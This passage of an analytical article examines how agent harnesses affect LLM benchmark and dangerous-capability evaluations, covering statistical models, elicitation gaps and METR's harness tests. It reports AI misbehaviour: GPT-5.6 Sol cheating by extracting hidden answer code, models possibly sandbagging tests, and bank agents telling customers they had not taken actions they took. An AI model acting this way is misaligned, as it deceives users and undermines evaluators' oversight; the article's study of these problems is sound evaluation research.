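|---|---|---|
| Model A1 | 2.0 | not run |
| Model A2 | 1.0 | not run |
| Model B1 | not run | 1.5 |
| Model B2 | not run | 0.5 |

If the harnesses are equally good, A1 is better than B1 by 0.5. But if lab 1's harness contributes 1.0 more than lab 2's, A1's ability is 1.0 and B1 is better by 0.5. Both explanations fit all four results exactly. So does any other difference between the harnesses, as long as the abilities of A1 and A2 change to compensate. More tasks or repeated runs would make the four numbers more precise but wouldn't help us choose between the explanations. We can still conclude from the data that A1 is better than A2 and B1 is better than B2.

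Bayesian software will still produce an estimate, because it starts from a prior, an assumption about which effects are likely. If the prior has model and harness effects equally spread around zero, the software attributes two-thirds of the average gap between the labs to the harnesses, because a single harness effect can account for the results of two models. A different prior would give a different split. Hardy and colleagues warn that priors can stabilise weak estimates but can't provide evidence for comparisons between disconnected groups.

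One more run, of B1 in lab 1's harness, connects the groups. If B1 has log-odds of 2.5 there, lab 1's harness contributes 1.0 more than lab 2's, and B1 is better than A1 by 0.5. More generally, Hardy and colleagues prove that an additive formula can compare all the models if lines drawn from each model to every harness it has run in form one connected network. Raising one model's ability without changing any fitted results requires lowering the contribution of every harness it ran in by the same amount and raising every other model in those harnesses to match. In a connected network, this raises all the models equally, so the differences between them stay the same.

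Noise accumulates when two models are compared only through a chain of other models. If the chain has four independent links, each with a standard error of 0.2, the comparison between the two models has a standard error of 0.4.

The comparison also assumes additivity, which can't be tested with a single connecting run. In the example, the formula predicts log-odds of 1.0 for A1 in lab 2's harness. If A1 actually gets 1.8, the benefit of lab 1's harness depends on the model. B1 would then lead A1 by 0.5 in lab 1's harness but trail it by 0.3 in lab 2's.

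### Estimates from Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a well-connected network of models and harnesses, because its creators ran every model in Terminus-2 and other teams submitted results from other harnesses. Ge and colleagues had data on 38 models in 112 model-harness pairings. They estimated each model's ability once from the Terminus-2 runs alone and once from all the pairings, using the additive formula. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.974.

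This is encouraging, but the test isn't very demanding. Ge and colleagues point out that models ran in only about three harnesses each on average, which may explain the high correlation. The Terminus-2 runs, about a third of the pairings, also went into both estimates. A stricter test would estimate ability from the other harnesses and then predict the Terminus-2 results.

A correlation of 0.974 also allows errors that matter when comparing the best models. At that correlation, abilities in one set typically differ from what the other set predicts by about 23% of their standard deviation, which would be about 0.45 if the standard deviation were 2. On the four coding benchmarks that Ge and colleagues combined, the three strongest models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6) are within 0.33 of each other.

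In a better test, Ge and colleagues held out some agents whose model and harness had each appeared in other pairings, and predicted which tasks those agents would solve. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 0.923. Using only each task's average solve rate gave 0.839, so knowing which tasks are hard accounts for much of the accuracy.

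The predictions of overall ability were rougher. For 30 held-out agents on SWE-bench Verified, they were off by 0.79 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance of success into 69%. Testing an agent on about ten random tasks gives an equally good estimate, so the formula gives a useful first guess for a new pairing but can't reliably rank the leading agents.

These results also don't establish that abilities and harness contributions add, because the accuracy measure barely distinguishes between very different ways of combining them. Ge and colleagues tried several on SWE-bench Verified. Adding the two terms gave an accuracy of 0.939, and using only the larger term, so that the smaller one had no effect, gave 0.937. Letting some models respond more strongly to the harness than others gave 0.939 again.

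Harness estimates are less reliable than model estimates. Of the 72 harnesses in the combined data, 46 appear only once, so each of their estimates rests on a single agent's results. Ge and colleagues note that a harness seen once with a capable model tends to rank high. The harness has probably received some of the credit due to the model, similar to the effect of the prior in the two-lab example.

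*How good is your harness?*, a 2026 ICML paper, also separates the effects of models and harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It finds that choosing the best harness raises scores about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses work better with some models than with others.

The estimates from *Agent Psychometrics* suggest when the first finding would hold. Its 15 strongest models span 2.0 units of ability, and its harnesses span 2.6, excluding the weakest, a simple retrieval baseline. For someone choosing among strong models, the harness could matter as much as the model. But all the models together, going back to GPT-3.5, span 8.7 units. Noise also widens the harness range, because many harnesses appear only once.

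### The Harbor mixed model

A mixed model combines fixed effects, such as a separate number for each named harness, with random effects, which the analyst treats as draws from a common distribution. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) fitted a mixed model to results from eight language models on 54 benchmarks, with three attempts at each of 6,627 tasks. They used fixed effects for models and harnesses and a random effect for each benchmark.

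The best and worst models differed by 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best and worst harnesses by 0.087. The model range is 5.2 times as large, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the model influences performance more than the harness does. But only half of the 32 possible pairings ran:

| | Terminus-2 | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT models | run | run | – | – |
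| Three Claude models | run | – | run | – |
| Two Gemini models | run | – | – | run |

Models from all three labs ran in Terminus-2, which makes it possible to estimate the additive effects. However, only GPT models ran in Codex, so the estimated Codex effect measures how much Codex helped GPT models compared with Terminus-2. The data don't show how Codex would work with Claude. Because the analysis has no interaction term, the estimate of Codex's general effect includes any special fit between Codex and GPT models.

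The gaps also affect comparisons between labs. Each native harness has its own term, which absorbs the average result of that lab's native runs. Differences between the labs' average model effects therefore depend entirely on the Terminus-2 runs, and the native runs help only to compare models from the same lab. If Terminus-2 suits one lab's models better than another's, the analysis will overestimate their relative ability.

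The ratio of 5.2, like the variance ratios from crossed experiments, depends on the choice of models, which here range from the tiny GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. Adjusting for the unequal numbers of models and harnesses lowers it to about 3.7, again assuming roughly normal effects. The model probably matters more than the harness across models that differ this much in ability.

An additive analysis can hide an interaction, as results on Harbor-Index show. Shi and colleagues selected its 82 hard tasks from the larger collection and ran Claude Opus 4.8 and six other companies' models on them in both Claude Code and Terminus-2, with one attempt per task.

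| Tasks solved | Claude Code | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17 | 13 |
| Six other models combined | 25 | 29 |
| Total | 42 | 42 |

A linear additive analysis of these seven models would find no difference between the harnesses, because Opus solved four more tasks in Claude Code and the other six models together solved four fewer. With so few tasks and only one attempt at each, chance could explain these differences. But if the pattern is real, an estimate of zero would mislead anyone using Opus.

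### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory estimates how far an evaluation's results would hold up if the evaluator had used other harnesses, tasks or runs. The analyst first decides what to rank. For ranking models, lasting differences between models are the signal, and anything that could change their order is error. If every model runs once in each of the same $n_h$ harnesses, the generalizability coefficient is

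$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + (\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_e^2)/n_h}$$

where the variances $\sigma_M^2$, $\sigma_I^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ refer to models, the model-harness interaction and run-to-run noise. The coefficient is roughly the correlation one would expect between the models' average scores in this evaluation and in a new one with different harnesses of the same kind.

Suppose the model variance is 9, the interaction 4 and the noise 2. With one run in one harness, the coefficient is 9/(9 + 6) = 0.60. With one run in each of four harnesses, it is 9/(9 + 1.5) = 0.86. Four runs in one harness would raise it only to 9/(9 + 4 + 0.5) = 0.67, because repeated runs reduce the noise but not the interaction. Even unlimited runs in one harness would give only 0.69.

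This formula omits differences between the harnesses' average scores because they affect every model equally when all models run in the same harnesses. If each model instead runs in one randomly chosen harness, the formula has to include those differences. With a variance of 5 between the harness averages, the coefficient would be 9/(9 + 5 + 4 + 2) = 0.45.

Hardy and colleagues applied the method to HAL. They calculated coefficients for ranking agents, which count the harness's effects as signal, and separate coefficients for ranking models, which count the interaction as error. The table includes five of HAL's nine benchmarks.

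| | Ranking agents | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GAIA | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Online Mind2Web | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A benchmark that ranks agents very reliably can therefore still be unreliable for comparing their models. Adding more tasks of the same kind would raise the coefficient for models by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few harnesses.

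The exact values are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two harnesses would agree on the order of the models. For Online Mind2Web, the estimate was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. When they combined the nine benchmarks, the standard deviation in log-odds was 0.79 for harness effects and 0.78 for model effects. The interval for harnesses ran from 0.06 to 1.74, so harnesses could matter far less than models or considerably more. The combined analysis also depends heavily on HAL's generalist harness, which links eight of the nine benchmarks. This harness may not be typical, since o3 solved none of the coding tasks in it.

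Model and harness effects look small as shares of the variation in individual attempts. In one of the checks by Hardy and colleagues, models accounted for about 3% and harnesses for 2%, while differences between tasks and between benchmarks accounted for 59%. Liu and Han cite a similar analysis by Srinivasan, in which the agent's average effect explained under 3%. The choice of model can still matter, because differences in task difficulty cancel out when every model attempts the same tasks.

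Hardy and colleagues also checked their model effects against four outside benchmarks. Rankings based on these effects agreed with the benchmarks better than rankings by simple average score, with a mean Kendall correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.46. Each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four differences was clearly larger than chance. Part of the improvement may be unrelated to harnesses, since a simple average also favours models that skipped the hardest benchmarks.

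The coefficient is almost useless when there are very few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured the safety of models in four harnesses on four benchmarks and had complete data for five models. Three alternative analyses gave coefficients of 0.58, 0.37 and 0.00, with intervals that all started at zero and ended between 0.75 and 0.89.

### Tuning, selection and interaction

These methods use a harness's name and results, which don't show how much work went into fitting it to the test. *Meta-Harness* (2026), which describes an automatic search for better harnesses, reports that several teams are optimising directly for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% in a harness produced by the search. The same model reportedly scored 81.8% in another harness, ForgeCode, but the *Meta-Harness* team couldn't reproduce that score from the public code and suspects it depends on unpublished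 components.

ForgeCode ranks seventh of the 72 harnesses in *Agent Psychometrics*. Its rank could reflect good general design, tuning to these particular tasks, or both, and no reanalysis of the same scores can separate them. Running the harness on new tasks would help. If developers tune a harness for only one model and never publish results with another, the formula also cannot separate the tuning from the model's ability.

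Missing results are sometimes harmless. Truong and Koyejo give the example of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that keeps adding problems. Its table of 72 models and 1,055 problems is 88.8% full because older models attempted only the earlier problems. Newer models tend to be stronger, but an item response formula can account for this because it estimates ability and difficulty separately and the models share many problems.

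The formula can't make the same correction when people choose which results to publish after seeing them. Suppose a harness is no better than average overall, but its benefit varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. If its builders publish results only for the models that benefited, the average published gain will be 0.4 in log-odds, enough to raise a 50% chance of success to 60%. The formula would attribute this gain to the harness.

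A strong interaction between model and harness makes predictions unreliable even when nobody has selected the results. For the ShellBench scores from Koc and colleagues, the additive formula predicts an overall score of about 68% for GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code, based on Astra's score in Codex and Claude Fable 5.2's scores in both harnesses. Astra actually scored 55.4%.

Adding an interaction term doesn't improve the prediction for a model-harness pairing that nobody has run. With no results from the pairing, the best estimate of its interaction is zero, so the prediction stays the same and only its margin of error grows. In HAL's data, the general and benchmark-specific interactions together have a standard deviation of about 0.66 in log-odds. If the predicted chance of success on a task is 50%, an interaction of that size would make the true chance about 34% or 66%, and only running the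 pairing would show which.

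## Claims about dangerous capabilities

Developers and governments test models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or automating AI research, and use the results to decide how to release the models. An attacker may later run the same model in a harness that no evaluator has tried. How much this matters depends on whether the evaluator claims that a model can do something, that it cannot, or that it is more dangerous than another model.

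Let $\tau$ be the score at which evaluators would call a capability dangerous, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of harnesses that someone could realistically build. The model has the dangerous capability if $B(M, h) \geq \tau$ for at least one harness in $\mathcal{H}$, and lacks it if $B(M, h) < \tau$ for every harness in $\mathcal{H}$. A comparison between models needs no threshold, but it does need an estimand, such as the difference between their scores in one shared harness.

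| Claim | Suitable test | A result that doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | Any harness, tuned freely | A lead over other models that all fall short of the threshold |
| The model cannot do X | The best harness a given attacker could build | A low score in a plain shared harness |
| The model is more dangerous than another | The same harness for both, or equal tuning for both | A new model's tuned score against an old model's published one |

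### "Can" and "cannot"

An evaluator who wants to show that a model can do something may tune the harness freely, because the test doesn't have to be fair to other models. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with a custom adapter is good evidence of what that model can do with suitable software, and its lower score in the standard harness doesn't weaken that evidence.

Success on a dangerous task is evidence of a model's capability only if it comes from the model. In the original ComtradeBench harness, a script with no language model scored almost as well as Kimi and Claude. A good check is to run a much weaker model in the same harness. If the weaker model also succeeds, the agent may still be dangerous, but not because of the new model.

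A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because a model that fails a test might pass with better prompts, better tools or further training. Evaluators call the search for these improvements elicitation, and nobody has a principled way to tell when it is complete. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that tests give only a lower bound on a model's capability. In one case they cite, which used a security benchmark's original set-up, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws of a certain type. In a new harness it exploited 71% on the first attempt, and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

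The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and the score that better elicitation would have obtained. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the paper's own simple harness, while the best public entry known to use that model solved 62.2%. The best harnesses typically used more computation, and many had prompts written for this benchmark, so some of the 29-point difference might not carry over to other coding work.

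A small gap between scores with low and high elicitation doesn't necessarily mean that a model is close to its limit. Pimpale and colleagues' low- and high-elicitation forecasts for January 2026 were 33 points apart on SWE-bench Verified (54% and 87%) but only 11 points apart on the security benchmark Cybench (55% and 66%). They attribute the smaller gap to people having put far less effort into getting good results on Cybench.

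Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failed test is not strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. That seems too general, because the strength of the evidence depends on how good the elicitation was. Suppose an evaluator thinks beforehand that the model has the capability with probability $p$, and that the test would reveal it, if it exists, with probability $q$. If a model without the capability always fails, then after a failed test the probability that the model has it is

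$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

With $p = 0.3$, a thorough test ($q = 0.8$) lowers the probability to 8%, while a cursory one ($q = 0.3$) lowers it only to 23%. But evaluators rarely know $q$, and they can easily overestimate it if they have tried only one harness.

The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. That may be enough for an attacker who can recognise a success and loses nothing by failing, even though an average score of 5% would make the model look harmless.

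### Matching the elicitation to the attacker

No evaluator can try every harness that anyone might build, so a claim that a model cannot do something is more useful if it specifies who is trying to make it do so. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, applies this idea in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which describes attackers as differing in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject, and the computing power available to them. Knowledge of the subject matters because an expert can write better prompts and judge whether an answer is any good.

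For an amateur, $\mathcal{H}$ might include little more than commercial products with ordinary prompts. A well-funded team could write its own harness, run many copies of the model and have specialists check the output. The same model could therefore exceed the threshold when the team uses it but fall below it when an amateur does.

The protocol is a checklist for researchers at AISI. Before testing a new prompt or harness, they choose a baseline and a type of analysis, and run a pilot. They keep the tasks used for tuning out of the final test. They look for egregious failures and fix them, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also report attempts that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. When a report claims that a model cannot do something, the list of failed attempts also helps readers judge how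 thorough the elicitation was.

AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. It also suggests that elicitation experiments could help with forecasting, because capabilities that take special effort to elicit now may indicate what later models will do without that effort.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could, in principle, rule out misuse by a given group of attackers if the evaluators are better at elicitation than the attackers. Evaluators can gain an advantage by testing a version of the model without safety training, or by training the model further on the dangerous task. The advantage disappears if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a state with specialists and a large budget.

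The argument is even weaker for a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Such a model might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit, or deliberately do badly on the test, and a better harness doesn't solve either problem.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

Barnett and Thiergart also suggested that models trained for long tasks might come to depend less on special harnesses. Some of the best evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI agents can do without human help. METR records how long human experts take on each task, then fits a curve to an agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines its main measure, the 50% time horizon, as the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The time horizon measures how difficult a task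 is, not how long the agent works on it.

METR has mostly used two harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before each step, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The harness then carries out the highest-rated action.

METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, but people often objected that Claude Code and Codex must be better, given how much work had gone into them. In February 2026, METR tested this by running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It changed both products slightly to show the agent its remaining token budget and to retry requests that timed out.

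METR then examined tasks where the native harness had done much worse, in case METR's own software was at fault. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. METR also had a language model check every run for cheating, and people reviewed the runs it flagged.

To compare the horizons, METR used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the results and recalculates both horizons.

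| Model | Native harness | METR's harness | Samples in which the native harness did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | ReAct | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Codex | Triframe | 14.5% |

For Opus 4.5, neither the native harness nor METR's own was clearly better. For GPT-5, Triframe did better than the native harness, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. METR concluded that native harnesses don't make a huge difference for these two models and probably don't for other recent ones.

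That conclusion is reasonable, but the percentages indicate only which harness seems better, not how large the difference could be. A very noisy comparison could also come out near 50%. In addition, each native harness was compared with whichever of METR's two harnesses did better with that model in METR's preliminary measurements, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. This is the right comparison for finding out whether METR's published horizons are too low, but it doesn't show that an arbitrary simple harness would do as well.

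Token budgets could have distorted the result, because each model had the same budget in every harness and a native harness might need more. The budget was 8 million tokens per attempt for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. METR measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code again with 32 million tokens because it was concerned that the results hadn't clearly levelled off by the end of the original budget. The preliminary horizon barely changed.

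METR mentions several other limits. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, might have done much better in Codex than ordinary GPT-5, although METR doubts it would have more than doubled the horizon. METR's adaptations of the two products were also rough, and telling the agents not to give up early might have helped them moderately.

Claude Code and Codex work well for programmers but had no clear advantage in this test. The transcripts suggest this is because people normally use them interactively, whereas METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, judged its solution poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. In several others, it wasted limited queries on a script that didn't print the results.

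METR also saw no major improvement when it ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 in Claude Code. In its 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own harness and under an hour in Codex. The two runs used somewhat different tasks, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Harnesses have made more difference in other evaluations, such as Starace's test of Opus 4.7 on harder GAIA questions, though the simple loop in that test also lacked some tools.

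In April 2026, outside critics argued that METR was underestimating the best agents because it didn't test Claude Code or Codex, which they credited with much of the recent progress in coding. They corrected the claim about testing when readers pointed out the February test, though one of them still found the result surprising. They also objected that METR's confidence intervals are very wide and that its suite has too few long tasks. A METR researcher replied that the width comes largely from uncertainty about the tasks, so differences between models are generally still significant. The researcher agreed that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was already too long for the suite to measure accurately, and said METR was working on longer tasks, which are hard to create even with enough money.

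The February test is inconclusive for current models. A harness with better memory or delegation might make little difference on tasks that take two or three hours but a large difference on tasks that take several days.

### Arguing that a model falls short

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how an evaluator can argue, without trying every harness, that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The report considers two dangers: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that can obtain and defend the resources to run independently of people. METR sought to show that the model fell so far short that a better harness was unlikely to make up the difference.

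METR started from the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (95% interval 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) and projected what OpenAI's models might reach over the next six months if past trends continued. Its worst case was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour horizon was too short for a model to pose either danger.

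A harness would have had to multiply the measured horizon by more than seven to reach 20 hours, and nothing in METR's comparisons suggests an effect that large. But the margin shrinks over the forecast period, and in the worst case for April 2026 a factor of 1.5 would have been enough. By then the argument depends heavily on METR's judgement that 20 hours is still safe.

METR also checked how far its measurement could be wrong. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. Both changes are small compared with the margin. METR might also have missed some elicitation methods, and for these it relied on an unverified statement from OpenAI that the company had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. The statement is still useful because OpenAI knows far more than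 an outside tester about what works with its models, but it can't cover methods that OpenAI hasn't discovered.

The same kind of argument was harder to make for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) found that this model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats attempts that involve cheating.

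| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is cautious when the claim is that a model can do a task, because an agent that reads the answer hasn't shown that it can, but less cautious when the claim is that a model cannot, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. METR also believes that the prompts in its harness can affect how often a model cheats.

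METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, so the judgement was mostly an inference from how similar models had performed.

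METR now warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure. Once a model solves most of the available tasks, evaluators can no longer show that it falls far short of dangerous capabilities, whatever harness they use.

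### Comparing models and years

To claim that one model is more dangerous than another, an evaluator has to test them on comparable terms. Using the same harness for both is one way to do this, but attackers will pick whichever harness suits their model. For questions about skilled attackers, it is therefore more relevant to compare how each model performs in its own best harness, provided that people have searched equally hard for both harnesses.

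METR's chart of time horizons is closer to a comparison of models that each use their best harness. METR first runs each new model on a small set of development tasks to choose among ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code, Codex and other harnesses, and to fix spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Keeping the two sets separate prevents the choice of harness from inflating the final score. But a difference between two models on the chart can still partly reflect how well the chosen harness suited each model.

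How much this matters depends on how far apart the models are. METR's estimates of the horizon's doubling time include 4 months for the more recent trend and 7 months for the longer one. If the horizon doubles every $D$ months, a harness that multiplies it by $f$ has the same effect as $D \log_2 f$ months of progress. Raising the horizon by half is therefore equivalent to two to four months of progress, and doubling it is equivalent to four to seven months.

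Effects of that size could easily reverse a comparison between successive models, though they would barely change one across several years. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was only 18% longer than GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, so a modest difference in how well the harnesses suited the two models could explain the whole gap. The wide confidence intervals matter less for this comparison than they seem to, because METR runs the models on largely the same tasks, and an unusual set of tasks tends to shift all the horizons together.

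Comparing a new model with last year's can exaggerate the increase in danger if the older score comes from a worse set-up, as GPT-5's first score on SWE-bench Pro did. A tie between the two doesn't show that the new model is no more dangerous if the harness hides differences between models, as ComtradeBench's original harness did.

An experiment with people can avoid some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, speeding up a script for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

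Participants can adjust their instructions to the model they have, which partly substitutes for tuning a harness. The result also reflects how developers use AI in research more closely than an autonomous test would. But it covers one task and two models from the same company, and it measures people working with AI rather than what the model could do alone.

### What developers and researchers disclose

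Outside evaluators depend on developers for access to models, and they are more likely to miss capabilities when that access is poor. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, and proposes three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only send prompts and read outputs, and they get minimal information about the model. At the middle level, they also get limited access to the model's internal workings and substantial information, including results of the developer's own tests. At the highest, they can examine the model fully and train it further.

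Evaluators need time as much as technical access, because they have to notice when a harness is failing and fix it. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A poor score after a few days could reflect the model, the harness or a bug that nobody had time to find.

OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol called "railfree", the model's raw reasoning, and a guide for outside assessors on setting up the Codex harness. The guide helps with elicitation by reducing the risk that outsiders will use the native harness badly. But even a well-configured native harness isn't necessarily the best one, as METR's results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggest.

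The September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a cautious summary by METR, which investigated whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's own research. METR (2026) had access through the interface for 10 business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR says it did not set out to check whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Citing the summary as proof that Opus 5.5 stayed below a threshold would turn a preliminary test into a claim about what the model cannot do.

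Evaluators with extensive access can still disagree with the developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and a lot of unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come well before the danger, so evidence of low risk shouldn't be treated as evidence that a model is below a particular threshold.

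Academic papers disclose much less. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used a language model to analyse 18,574 papers that test AI in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields, and checked a sample by hand. They obtained the full text of 4,766 papers. For 3,052 of these, they could determine which settings a complete report would have to mention, such as tools, prompts and reasoning mode. Of those 3,052, only 36 (1.2%) mentioned all of them. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% disclosed tool use. Among papers on reasoning models, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on. Complete disclosure rose from 0.6% of papers in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

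Few of these papers are about dangerous capabilities, but many make the same mistake of treating one result as a limit on what AI can do. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. The median paper's best model trailed the best available at the time by about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on Epoch AI's capability index. They had to guess the test date for most papers. Among the 746 that gave a date and had a scored model, the median lag was about a third as large.

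The audit found no sign that papers with negative conclusions tested older models than papers with positive ones. Weak elicitation may still partly explain a negative result, but these papers disclose too little for readers to tell.

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how poor elicitation could add up, with a chain of nine downgrades that lowers a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9%. The chain is a poor estimate of the elicitation gap because six of its steps are rough bounds from other comparisons, and the three measured steps also switch to an older model. For example, the step labelled "scaffold" replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it combines a model effect with a harness effect. They present the chain as an illustration and acknowledge the problem.

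### Safety behaviour also depends on the harness

Developers test what models can do and also how they behave, for example whether they follow rules or give biased answers. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras tested six models answering directly and in three harnesses, using 60,112 scored responses to questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusal. Two of the harnesses, a ReAct loop and a multi-agent design, each changed the overall safety score by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

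Map-reduce divides a question among several workers and combines their answers. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options when dividing the question, so the workers answered an open-ended question instead. Gringras tested the effect of format separately and found that removing the options changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks. The two formats also need different scoring methods, which may explain part of that change.

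A different harness that gave every worker the whole question made almost no difference. On the multiple-choice questions, models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without it. On the open-ended ones, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it. This suggests that much of what looks like a harness effect on safety can come from a change in the question.

The average effects hide large differences between models. On questions that test whether a model flatters the user, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

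Those tests mostly score answers to questions, but *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested agents' actions in a simulated bank. Four open models acted as customer-service agents under rules based on European law about loans, refunds, money laundering and other matters. Each model ran in five harnesses on the same 156 cases. A program checked the agents' actions to see whether they broke a rule or refused something the rules allowed.

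Averaged over the models, the share of cases handled correctly ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across harnesses, but for one Qwen model it ranged from 82.1% to 93.6%. That model ranked first of the four when a second copy of it reviewed each action, and last when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its context. For one DeepSeek model, the harness made no detectable difference. The evidence that harness effects differ between models is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07), and stronger models might behave differently.

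The reviewing harness reduced rule-breaking from 9.6% of cases to 6.4% without making the agents refuse more permitted requests. But it didn't help the agents apply the time limit for cancelling a loan, probably because the reviewer made the same mistakes with dates as the agents.

An evaluator can also misjudge such a test by reading only the conversation. In 26% of the violations, the agent took an action and then told the customer it hadn't, so that evaluator would have recorded a correct refusal.

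## Choosing and reporting a design

An evaluator comparing language models as agents can choose from four main designs. The table shows how many runs each design would take with three models, 200 tasks and three attempts per task.

| Design | Question it answers | Runs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared harness | Which model does better in this harness? | 1,800 | Mistaking a good fit with the harness for a better model |
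| Native harnesses | Which developer's agent does better? | 1,800 | Crediting the model with its developer's engineering |
| Grid with three harnesses | How far does the gap between models depend on the harness? | 5,400 | Treating three harnesses as if they represented all harnesses |
| Best harness after equal tuning | How well can each model do with the same effort? | 1,800 plus tuning | Ending the search close to one model's best and far from another's |

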